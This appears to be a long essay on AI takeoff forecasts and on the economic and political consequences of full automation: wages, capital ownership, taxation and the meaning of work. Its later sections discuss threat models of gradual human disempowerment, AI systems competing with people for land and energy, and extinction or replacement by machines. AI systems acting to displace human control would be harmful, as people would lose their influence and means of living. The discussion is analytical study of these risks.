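METR's assessment changed some forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely than he did before the assessment. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. thezvi changed his view only slightly because he had already expected something similar. All three belong to a small community of people who follow AI risk closely and read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters.

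Comparing forecasts is difficult because they give dates for different events:

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Research speeds up about as much as METR found at Anthropic | Early 2027 |
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| Shlegeris | Superintelligence | One in three chance by November 2027 |
| AI 2027, darker ending | Superintelligence | End of 2027 |
| Todd | AI research at Anthropic is close to fully automated | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
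| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance the field | March 2028 (a goal) |
| METR's simple model | AI does 99% of AI R&D | About 2032 |
| Expert surveys, as used by Burtsev | AGI | Around 2050 |

Some of the spread comes from definitions. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads, which were 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through them reaches 100% in about November 2027. But people supervise the work that Claude leads, so even at 100% Anthropic could still depend on their judgment. The remaining tasks are also likely to be harder than the ones Claude took over first, so Claude may reach 100% later than the line implies.

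OpenAI's goal also allows for human supervision, so OpenAI could meet it in March 2028, as planned, even if 99% automation takes until about 2032, as METR's model predicts. By most definitions, AGI is further away still, because it has to match people at work that AI research doesn't involve. Someone could consistently expect automated AI research within two years and AGI much later if they doubted that the first would quickly lead to the second.

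Todd's dates are extrapolations, OpenAI's is a target, and Shlegeris gives a probability for a single year. If the chance of superintelligence were one in three in every year until it arrived, the cumulative chance would reach one half after about 1.7 years, in the middle of 2028. Quoting only "superintelligence by November 2027" makes Shlegeris's forecast sound more confident than it is.

Definitions don't explain the whole difference, however, because Shlegeris gives superintelligence, a more demanding milestone than 99% automation of AI research, a substantial chance of arriving years before METR's model has AI research almost fully automated. The model predates METR's visit to Anthropic, so new evidence may explain part of the difference. The rest is a disagreement about the feedback loop. In a scenario Rodriguez describes, the acceleration keeps doubling, so two years of progress takes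 one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. On that path, superintelligence is a few doublings away. If the pace instead settles at about twice the old one, progress that would have taken a decade still takes five years.

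## Whether all other work follows

These forecasts are mostly about AI research, and a system that can do AI research can't necessarily run a kitchen or mend a roof. Under Premise 4, the resulting systems can also do all other work. They might do this by writing software for each job, learning jobs as a new employee does, or designing robots.

### Software, general systems and robots

Programmers have always automated other people's jobs, and Lemire, in Communications of the ACM, described the entire software industry as a machine for doing this. If programs cost almost nothing, companies could automate tasks that were never worth a programmer's time, such as one clinic's way of booking follow-up visits. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* gives an early example. Until August 2025, Codex, the company's coding agent, accounted for less than 10% of the average employee's tokens. Now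 every department, including Legal and Recruiting, uses Codex as its main AI tool. However, OpenAI sells Codex, and its lawyers probably adopt new software faster than most lawyers.

Even if programming is cheap, someone still has to decide what the program should do. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. An insurance clerk may sense which garages pad their bills but be unable to state a rule for spotting them. If nobody can state the rule, automated programmers can't write it into a program, however many of them there are.

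A general system could get round this by learning from examples and practice. It would have an advantage over people, because millions of copies could work at once and share what each had learned, as Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* points out. But current models seem poor at learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. By July they had shown little sign of learning from experience.

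Models also do far worse on whole projects than on separate tasks. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent at the index's launch did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. By mid-2026 the best result was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. Another test uses office projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

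These scores understate what the models can do, since one flaw can cause an otherwise finished project to fail. Tests with higher scores overstate it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of digital work, including the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could take over a profession. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*).

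Physical work needs robots, and an AI's skill at programming is a poor predictor of its skill at physical tasks. The skills people find effortless are often the hardest to engineer, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning for very little time.

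The paradox describes past experience, and millions of AI researchers might overcome it, but they would still need physical trials. A coding agent can run a test thousands of times in an hour, whereas a robot learning to load a dishwasher has to handle real plates in real time. Simulation helps only to the extent that it matches reality.

Much work is physical. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used surveys of what each occupation involves, such as working outdoors or operating vehicles, to estimate that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs paid 46% of wages. The other 63% of jobs number roughly 100 million, although many include some desk work that AI could take over.

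Even with a perfect robot design, building the factories and the robots would take years, unless the robots could also build the factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 540,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, most of them unsuited to such jobs. At that rate, building one robot for each of the 100 million jobs would take about 185 years. If production doubled every year, it would take about eight years. Robots that worked day and night could each replace several people, so fewer might be enough.

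Some work may stay with people even when a machine could do it. The law may require a licensed doctor to sign a prescription, and customers may want a person. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is strong for medicine but weak where the person is part of what people are paying for. Chess fans, for example, still watch grandmasters even though chess software can beat any of them.

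### Which work comes first

Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would also give a company a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also know more about their own work, and have more data on it, than anyone else.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give two reasons to expect AI to automate much ordinary work first, one about economic value and the other about difficulty.

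American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about a fifth of this growth to research and development, and about half to workers having more equipment and buildings. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. On these figures, both an AI company and the economy would gain more from automating ordinary jobs than from automating research.

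The figures probably understate how much research contributes to growth. Hospitals can buy scanners only because somebody invented them, so some of the growth from new equipment depends on earlier research. The figures also come from a period when nobody could multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating research alone would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

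They argue that research is hard to automate because it takes more than reasoning. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others called for things like laboratory skills, special equipment or running a long study. An AI that could do all of this, they argue, would already have taken over many more routine jobs. AI research doesn't involve laboratory work, so the example exaggerates the difficulty for that field. But it does need good judgment over long projects, which is where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed.

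*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives further reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. If the first capable AI workers are expensive to run, companies will use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are very well paid. Mistakes also matter less in research, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. And few laws require a human to do AI research.

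So far, the evidence on the order of events favours Chan and colleagues. Erdil and Barnett predicted several waves of highly visible job losses before AI greatly sped up technology. By autumn 2026, AI had probably doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, if METR is right, but payroll data up to June showed no widespread job losses. By Anthropic's ratings, Claude led a quarter of the company's research at a time when agents were completing fewer than one in twenty freelance projects. These two measures are very different, and neither kind of work is close to full automation, so the order could still change.

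Erdil and Barnett agree that AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all valuable work, so the dispute mainly affects how much warning people get. If ordinary jobs are automated first, voters and governments will have years of experience with automation before research accelerates. If AI research is automated first, most people may notice little until the systems are very capable.

### What employers have adopted

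Surveys show AI spreading through ordinary businesses at a moderate pace. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share kept rising by six points a year, it would take about 13 years to reach every firm, though new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

Large companies are adopting AI faster. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five American workers now delegates tasks to AI instead of to other people.

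All these figures measure the use of AI, and a firm that drafts its emails with AI counts the same as one that has replaced its accounts department. They are weak evidence of what AI could do, but good evidence that employers outside the AI industry need time to reorganise. The flat profit figure is also what one would expect if AI speeds up some steps of a business while other steps limit the overall gain.

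### Weak links and economic growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a growth model around this effect, in which production combines many tasks. If these tasks are poor substitutes for one another, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, however fast the others get better. Economists call such tasks weak links.

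Suppose that AI does all the jobs Dingel and Neiman classed as remote, in unlimited quantity and for free. These jobs pay 46% of wages, which leaves 54% of the work to people. To keep the example simple, assume that labour was the only input before, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output then depends on whether the displaced workers can move into the remaining jobs:

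| | Output | Pay in the remaining jobs | Pay of displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can move | 1.9 times as high | 3.4 times as high | Nothing |
| Everyone can move | 3.4 times as high | 3.4 times as high | 3.4 times as high |

In both cases, growth then stops unless people get better at the work that is left, no matter how many AI workers are added. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, distinguishes between adding digital workers for tasks that AI can already do and widening the range of tasks it can do. When there are weak links, only widening that range keeps growth going for long.

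The example also shows why partial automation can raise wages. Once everything else is free, the remaining human work is the only scarce input, and it earns all the income. The people doing that work would lose this advantage once AI could do their jobs too.

Many growth models predict that an economy with no weak links left would grow by 20% a year or more, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Some predict infinite output in a finite time, which economists call an economic singularity. As with infinite software efficiency, this result means that the equations no longer describe anything real.

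In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to tell whether such a singularity was coming. He reasoned that growth can accelerate without limit only if computing can substitute well for labour and other ordinary inputs. If growth were heading that way, national statistics should first show productivity growth speeding up, capital earning a rising share of income, and computers and software making up a rising share of capital. Nordhaus checked these and other signs and concluded that a singularity was not near.

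His data predate ChatGPT, so we can't learn much about today's AI from them. The tests are still useful because they look for effects across the whole economy, which a benchmark score would not show. However, they may detect those effects late. Epoch calculates that official figures understate American economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States.

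### Wages in a race with automation

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled how wages change on the way to full automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank all human tasks by complexity and assume machines take over the simplest first. In their model, automation lowers wages by crowding people into fewer tasks, while new capital raises them by producing more of everything else, which makes the remaining human work more valuable.

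The outcome for wages depends on whether complex tasks run out. If there are always enough harder ones, wages may rise forever. If there is a most complex task that people can do, wages collapse when machines can do it too. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. A shortage of a resource in fixed supply, such as land, makes the fall worse.

Past experience seems to fit the scenario in which tasks never run out. Lemire quotes the economist David Autor's finding that 60% of today's occupational specialties didn't exist 80 years ago. But as with compilers, people could move into new work because the machines of the time couldn't do it, so we can infer little from this precedent about a general system that could learn any job.

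### The price of replacing a person

Restrepo's model starts where Korinek and Suh's transition ends, with AI that can do every kind of work if it has enough compute. He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the value of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are energy production, logistics and science. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which perhaps includes live performance and hospitality. In the long run, machines do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

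Wages then depend on what it would cost to replace a person with compute. Suppose that a machine needs α units of compute to do what a worker does in an hour. By working for an hour, she frees that compute for something else. If each unit earns *A* elsewhere, her hour is worth

wage = *A* × α

An employer won't pay a person more than the cost of the compute a machine would need to do the same work. People therefore earn the most in work that takes machines the most compute, which might be plumbing rather than programming if Moravec was right. Wages are below this limit in supplementary work that machines have left to people, since otherwise machines would do that work too.

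Chip rental prices give a rough value for *A*. The H100, an Nvidia AI chip, rented for close to $3 an hour in August 2026, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its price to $4.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

The value of α is much harder to estimate. One way is to suppose that a machine needs as much computation as a human brain. Epoch uses 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, while Restrepo cites 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The other way is to count the tokens a model uses on tasks it can already do. Epoch found that GPT-5 would need between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a working day's worth of METR's software tasks. Epoch's estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity imply that an H100 in use performs about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or produces about 1.6 million tokens an hour. These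 figures give the following limits on wages:

| Computation needed to replace a worker | H100 chips | Limit at $3 per chip-hour | Limit at $4.50 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 tokens a day | 0.06 | $0.18 an hour | $0.27 an hour |
| 8 million tokens a day | 0.6 | $1.80 an hour | $2.70 an hour |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second | 4 | $12 an hour | $19 an hour |
| Brain at 10¹⁶ | 41 | $120 an hour | $190 an hour |
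| Brain at 10¹⁸ | 4,100 | $12,000 an hour | $19,000 an hour |

The limit could therefore be anything from a few cents to far more than almost anyone earns. For work that AI can already do, the token figures are better evidence, because they come from machines doing the work. The brain figures are guesses about all other work. A machine may not need to copy the brain's computation to do a person's job, just as a calculator does arithmetic without copying it.

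Both *A* and α will change. The price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. But Epoch estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a limit of $190 an hour would drop to about $15 after one year and just over $1 after two. In Restrepo's model, α eventually stops falling, but nobody knows at what level.

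The model allows for either a gradual or an abrupt transition. If compute is scarce, AI takes over a task only once there are enough chips to make it worthwhile, and wages change gradually. If the limit is instead what AI can do, companies automate each task as soon as a system is capable of it, and wages can drop suddenly. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. Compute was already cheap enough for tasks like that, so an abrupt transition seems more likely, at least for work done on a computer.

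Human labour's share of all income shrinks towards zero, though perhaps slowly. It can't exceed the share of the world's total computing, human and machine, that workers supply. If 3.5 billion workers each supply 10¹⁶ operations a second, machines would need about 35,000 times the capacity Restrepo gives for today before labour's share had to fall below half. That would take about 15 years if computing capacity doubled every year. Epoch's token-based method implies a shorter time. It suggests that OpenAI alone had enough chips in 2025 for about 7 million digital workers (range 400,000 to 300 million), and about nine doublings would bring that number up to the size of the world's workforce.

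Restrepo finds steady growth and no explosion, even with AI doing all the science. In his equations, output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, output grows by 40%. But he assumes that compute grows at a constant rate regardless of scientific discoveries, and that better science doesn't make AI cheaper to run. These assumptions exclude the software loop that premise 3 depends on, so his result isn't evidence against that premise.

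### Comparative advantage and the horses

Many economists expect people to keep some paid work because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo used this principle in 1817 to show that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at making everything. The economist Noah Smith applied it to AI in 2024. He argued that as long as chips are limited, companies will use them where they earn the most and leave other work to people, even if AI would do that work better.

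For example, suppose the chips needed to replace a bookkeeper for an hour could earn $100 doing research, and her employer would pay at most $30 for an hour of bookkeeping. Using the chips for bookkeeping would waste $70, so she keeps her job. Now suppose chips become so plentiful that another hour of research on them is worth only $5. The employer can have the books done by machine for $5, and will pay her no more than that.

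Restrepo explains why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that any essential work will be left to people. If machines did some essential tasks and people did the rest, the machines' output would keep growing while human output stayed the same. The human tasks would become bottlenecks, and their value would rise until it was worthwhile to use machines for them too. Ricardo's principle still holds, because when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country can still make both goods and set the prices.

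The horse is the best-known counterexample to the optimistic view. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that human workers could be displaced in the same way. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Comparative advantage guarantees that such a wage exists, but not that it is enough to live on.

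Restrepo's main reply to this sort of pessimism is a thought experiment in which a group of workers moves to a zone without advanced AI and carries on as before. They would produce as much as they used to. If markets work well, total wages outside the zone can't be lower than that, because workers would otherwise do better inside it. In his model, workers as a group therefore end up at least as well off as before AI.

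The argument depends on what the people in the zone would need. Restrepo compares his future with an economy in which computers do none of the work, but today's workers already depend on computers and other machines. A zone that kept today's wages would need its share of these, along with land and energy. If a data centre can pay ten times as much for a field as a farmer can, the farmer loses the field. Horses were in the same position because they owned no pasture. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when land or energy is scarce. He expects AI to help produce more of such things, and he shows that wages and rents together would still rise. Someone who pays rent but doesn't collect it could still be worse off, so much depends on who owns the land and the machines.

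The thought experiment is also about total wages. A translator whose pay falls by 90% gains nothing when electricians' pay doubles, unless she can become an electrician or someone shares the gains with her.

Comparative advantage therefore supports the claim that people will have paid work as long as compute is scarce and hiring a person costs little beyond the wage. The horse analogy is the better guide once the wage falls below the cost of living, which can happen while there are still jobs for everyone. At the token-based limit of $2.70 an hour, a 40-hour week would pay $108. This might buy more than it does now if machines made food and clothes very cheaply, but they can't make more land in the middle of a city. A minimum wage of $7.25, the American federal rate since 2009, wouldn't help, because no employer would pay that for work a machine does for $2.70.

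## What happens to people whose labour is not needed

Someone whose work is worth only $2.70 an hour could still live well if she owned enough shares, or if the government gave everyone part of the new output. Low wages alone therefore don't establish premise 5. People whose labour is not needed could lose their income, their political power or their sense of purpose, and they could lose one without losing the others. In Qatar, for example, citizens receive generous benefits paid for by natural gas but have little say in government. A retired teacher in France has a pension and a vote, but may lack a sense of purpose.

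### Income and ownership

Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, and 60% of this goes to workers. AI then raises output to 1,000, while labour's share falls to 5%. Total wages fall from 60 to 50, and capital owners' income rises from 40 to 950. A 10% tax on output would raise 100 units, the country's entire former output, which is enough to give everyone the old average income.

Total wages fall in this example only because labour's share of output shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. They would stay the same if labour kept 6% of the new output, and would more than triple if it kept 20%.

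Without a tax, living standards would depend on who owns the capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcaster, lists how American households divided the ownership of public companies in 2023. If they divided the 950 units in the same way, each household would get the following income from capital, where 1 is the old average income:

| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks | Capital income per household |
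|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | 513 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 41 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 1.4 |
| Bottom half | 1% | 0.2 |

The 10% tax would give each household another 1, five times what the bottom half would get from its shares. The table somewhat exaggerates the inequality, because other capital, especially housing, is more evenly owned. But Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation, because they don't help anyone build or run robots.

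Trammell and Patel revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich bought more machines, there were too few workers to use them all, so returns fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would end this effect, and whoever saved the most and earned the highest returns would keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

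The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise it to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

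Small investors may not earn the same return, because many fast-growing AI companies are private and sell shares only to large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would have a similar problem, because they have been catching up by giving underused workers modern equipment, and that would no longer help if production didn't need workers.

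Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital, which countries would have to agree on. An investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country would have twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but within a year if it earns 100%.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. Labour's share approaches zero only if machines can perfectly replace people at everything, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. Capital can do that only if new machines stay profitable however many there are. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes existing machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a return of 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% a year. Albrecht thinks capital's share might level off at 70 or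 80%. If output rose tenfold, total wages would then be far higher than today, so the dispute affects whether most people would need transfers at all.

He also argues that workers would end up paying a capital tax. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 20% tax on returns means an investment has to earn 6.25% before tax to be worth making, so people build fewer machines. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. An international agreement wouldn't prevent this, because savers can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

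This objection is strongest while most people still live on wages. In the old economy, a tax on capital that took a tenth of output would raise 10 units, but workers would lose as much if it caused wages to fall by a sixth. In the tenfold economy, even if the same tax cut output by a fifth and halved wages, it would raise 80 units while workers lost 25.

### Taxing consumption, then machines

Anton Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood offer a way round Albrecht's problem in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). They recommend different taxes for two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. At this stage, governments should mainly tax consumption. Owners would pay tax on the profits they spent but not on those they reinvested, so the tax wouldn't discourage them from building machines.

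The change would be large, because about three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a shorter version of the argument. Under their plan, a person would pay tax on a chatbot subscription, but a factory using the same AI would not. They advise against taxing robots or compute for now, because such taxes would discourage useful investment. That advice would suit AI companies, and Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, but it also follows from standard tax theory.

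In the second stage, AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything. Little human consumption is left to tax, so the government takes a fraction of the systems' assets each year. A higher rate gives people more now but leaves less to grow. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. If the assets were worth 1,000 units and grew by 20% a year, a 4% tax would raise 40 units in the first year, and both the assets and the revenue would grow by 16% a year.

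A consumption tax could raise too little even if the owners were human. If the owners in the tenfold economy spent only 95 of their 950 units, a tax on their spending could never raise 100. The tax would also leave them owning the machines. This is Trammell and Patel's main reason for redistributing capital itself, since they want to spread power as well as income.

Governments could also act before wages fall. Korinek and Lockwood suggest public funds that invest in AI companies, policies that give everyone a stake in those companies, and voluntary promises by the companies to share exceptional profits. These would cost little if AI proved less important than expected, and would pay most if it replaced most labour. People who already owned shares would also depend less on future politicians than people waiting for a transfer.

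### Whether people keep political power

Redistribution needs a government that is willing to carry it out. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in a democracy after full automation, because it would no longer have to reward hard work with high incomes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that governments would go on serving people they didn't need. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

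1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Some existing incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI makes it easier to act on them.
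5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to influence laws.
6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

This could happen without any AI system disobeying its instructions. A company that insisted on human managers might lose to one that didn't, and a country might automate its army because its rivals had. This scenario therefore differs from a sudden loss of control over AI or a seizure of power by a few people.

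For governments, premise 2 rests on their need for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave states a reason to educate their people and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A government with automated police and income from AI companies would have less to fear from its citizens. Laws might still give people the vote, but the government would risk less by repealing those laws.

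Redistribution could make people more dependent on the government. In the tenfold economy, workers would get 50 units from wages and up to 100 from the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government gains economic power over its citizens when it provides most of their income, so redistribution makes it more important that the government stays honest.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In the mild case, people would become richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, as AI systems made more of its decisions and used more of its resources. In the severe case, AI systems would compete with people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities. Output could rise rapidly before either outcome, so growth figures alone would be a poor warning.

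### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays that compared AI to oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to build schools or listen to taxpayers, because its income doesn't depend on how productive its people are. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, both the government and the largest companies would have less reason to invest in people.

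The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect, since those states still need people to serve as soldiers and run ministries. But the evidence about oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, dictatorships with oil have been less likely than others to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

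Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it invests the revenue in a public fund that was worth around $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant. This suggests that a country with strong institutions can become rich from a resource and keep those institutions. Today's democracies also had their institutions before AI wealth. But most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a government doesn't need its people's labour.

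Pensioners are a better test of whether voters need jobs to have influence. In the 2024 American presidential election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with about half of those under 25, and politicians of both parties are reluctant to cut pensions. Conversely, most workers in Qatar are foreigners whose labour the country badly needs, yet they have almost no political power. Political influence evidently depends a great deal on who is allowed to vote and organise, and not only on who does the work.

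Pensioners are good evidence that a group can keep power without working, but weaker evidence about a society in which nobody's work is needed. They live among working people, many of whom are their children or expect to become pensioners themselves. Human officials count their votes, and human police enforce the results.

Trammell and Patel think people could keep power on purpose even if it no longer came with their jobs. They compare this to exercise, which people once got at work and now get at the gym. They suggest that power can also come from the ability to cause harm, which AI may spread more widely. In a comment on their essay, a member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team replies that the ability to cause harm is a poor foundation for democracy, because weapons that threaten people do little to a government that runs on machines. The commenter adds that if such weapons did threaten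 the government, it would have a reason to keep its population small and closely watched.

A more promising idea is to give citizens AI of their own. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society groups to have systems that can detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. Such a system could read a thousand-page bill for a tenant and find the clause that weakens her rights. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. But a landlord with a thousand times the tenant's compute might outmatch her system, and knowing her rights is of little use if no court will enforce them. AI for citizens would therefore help most while courts and elections still work.

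*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote and strike, and they might do both to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country that holds back may fall behind those that don't, so holding back would need international agreement. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

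Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that automation would remove one of the main supports of political rights, but give less reason to think that every other support would fail too. Much probably depends on how fast automation happens, because voters who have years to respond could build new protections while governments still need their labour.

### Purpose without work

Even people with money and a vote might not know what to do with their time. In the classic study of this problem, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory closed at the start of the Great Depression. They found that unemployed villagers did less in their free time than they had when they were working. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free.

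But the villagers were also poor, and they lived in a society that expected adults to work. A German study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) tried to separate these effects by following long-term unemployed people into retirement. They had no job before or after retiring, so their daily lives hardly changed, yet they became noticeably more satisfied with their lives. The likely reason is that nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If this is right, some of the misery of unemployment would disappear in a society where hardly anyone worked.

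Having money without a job isn't obviously harmful. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives many years later. However, most winners keep working, and pensioners, who mostly don't, can look back on a career. No study has observed a whole society that never needed its people to work.

If work benefits people in ways they don't appreciate, governments might pay them to do it even when machines could do it better. Korinek and Lockwood cite a finding that making transfers conditional on work is worthwhile only if work has such unappreciated benefits. Otherwise people are better off receiving the money unconditionally and deciding for themselves how to spend their time.

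In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in which machines make nearly all practical effort pointless, including much of what people do for leisure. People would have no reason to run for their health if a pill worked better, or to study a language if a device could put it directly into the brain. Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain, such as pleasure, beauty, activities people enjoy for their own sake, and games that set artificial goals. Some things also have to come from a particular person. A man who has promised to speak at his friend's funeral can't keep the promise by sending a machine, even if it would give a better speech.

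Chess is the best evidence that people can keep caring about something machines do better. By 2025 the largest chess website had more than 200 million registered members. Software would improve players' moves, but tournaments ban those who secretly consult it because players and spectators care that a person found the moves.

Chess shows that skill and competition can survive without being useful, but that is little comfort to someone who mainly wants to be useful. Nobody ever played chess because other people needed them to. A nurse may find her work meaningful because her patients would suffer without her, and a game can't replace that.

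### Extinction, heirs and merger

Earlier writers on the singularity looked further ahead, to the fate of humanity. Vinge discussed the possibility of extinction and quoted the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. Vinge thought there might be even worse outcomes, in which human-level minds survived only as parts of larger machines and some of those minds did nothing but process signals.

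Vinge's best hope was for people to become their own successors. He called this intelligence amplification, and thought it easier than building AI from nothing because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His examples included better computer interfaces, chess teams that combine people and programs, and direct links between brains and computers. He had also hoped that this route would be clearly safer, but gave up that hope because enhanced people could form a sinister elite and would keep their evolved aggression, which a newly designed mind might not have.

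This hope assumes that technology can improve people fast enough to keep up with machines. It is also good news for humanity only if the improved minds still count as us, which is a value judgement. Vinge doubted that they would feel much kinship with their former selves. He argued that a mind that never grew would repeat itself after a few thousand years, and that one that grew enough might have little in common with the person it had been. He also thought that ideas of good and evil developed for separate individuals wouldn't fit minds that could merge and copy themselves.

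Moravec was more willing to see people replaced. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would inherit its culture instead of its genes. He expected people to live comfortably for a time on taxes from fully automated companies, but thought people should eventually make way for the machines, as parents do for their children.

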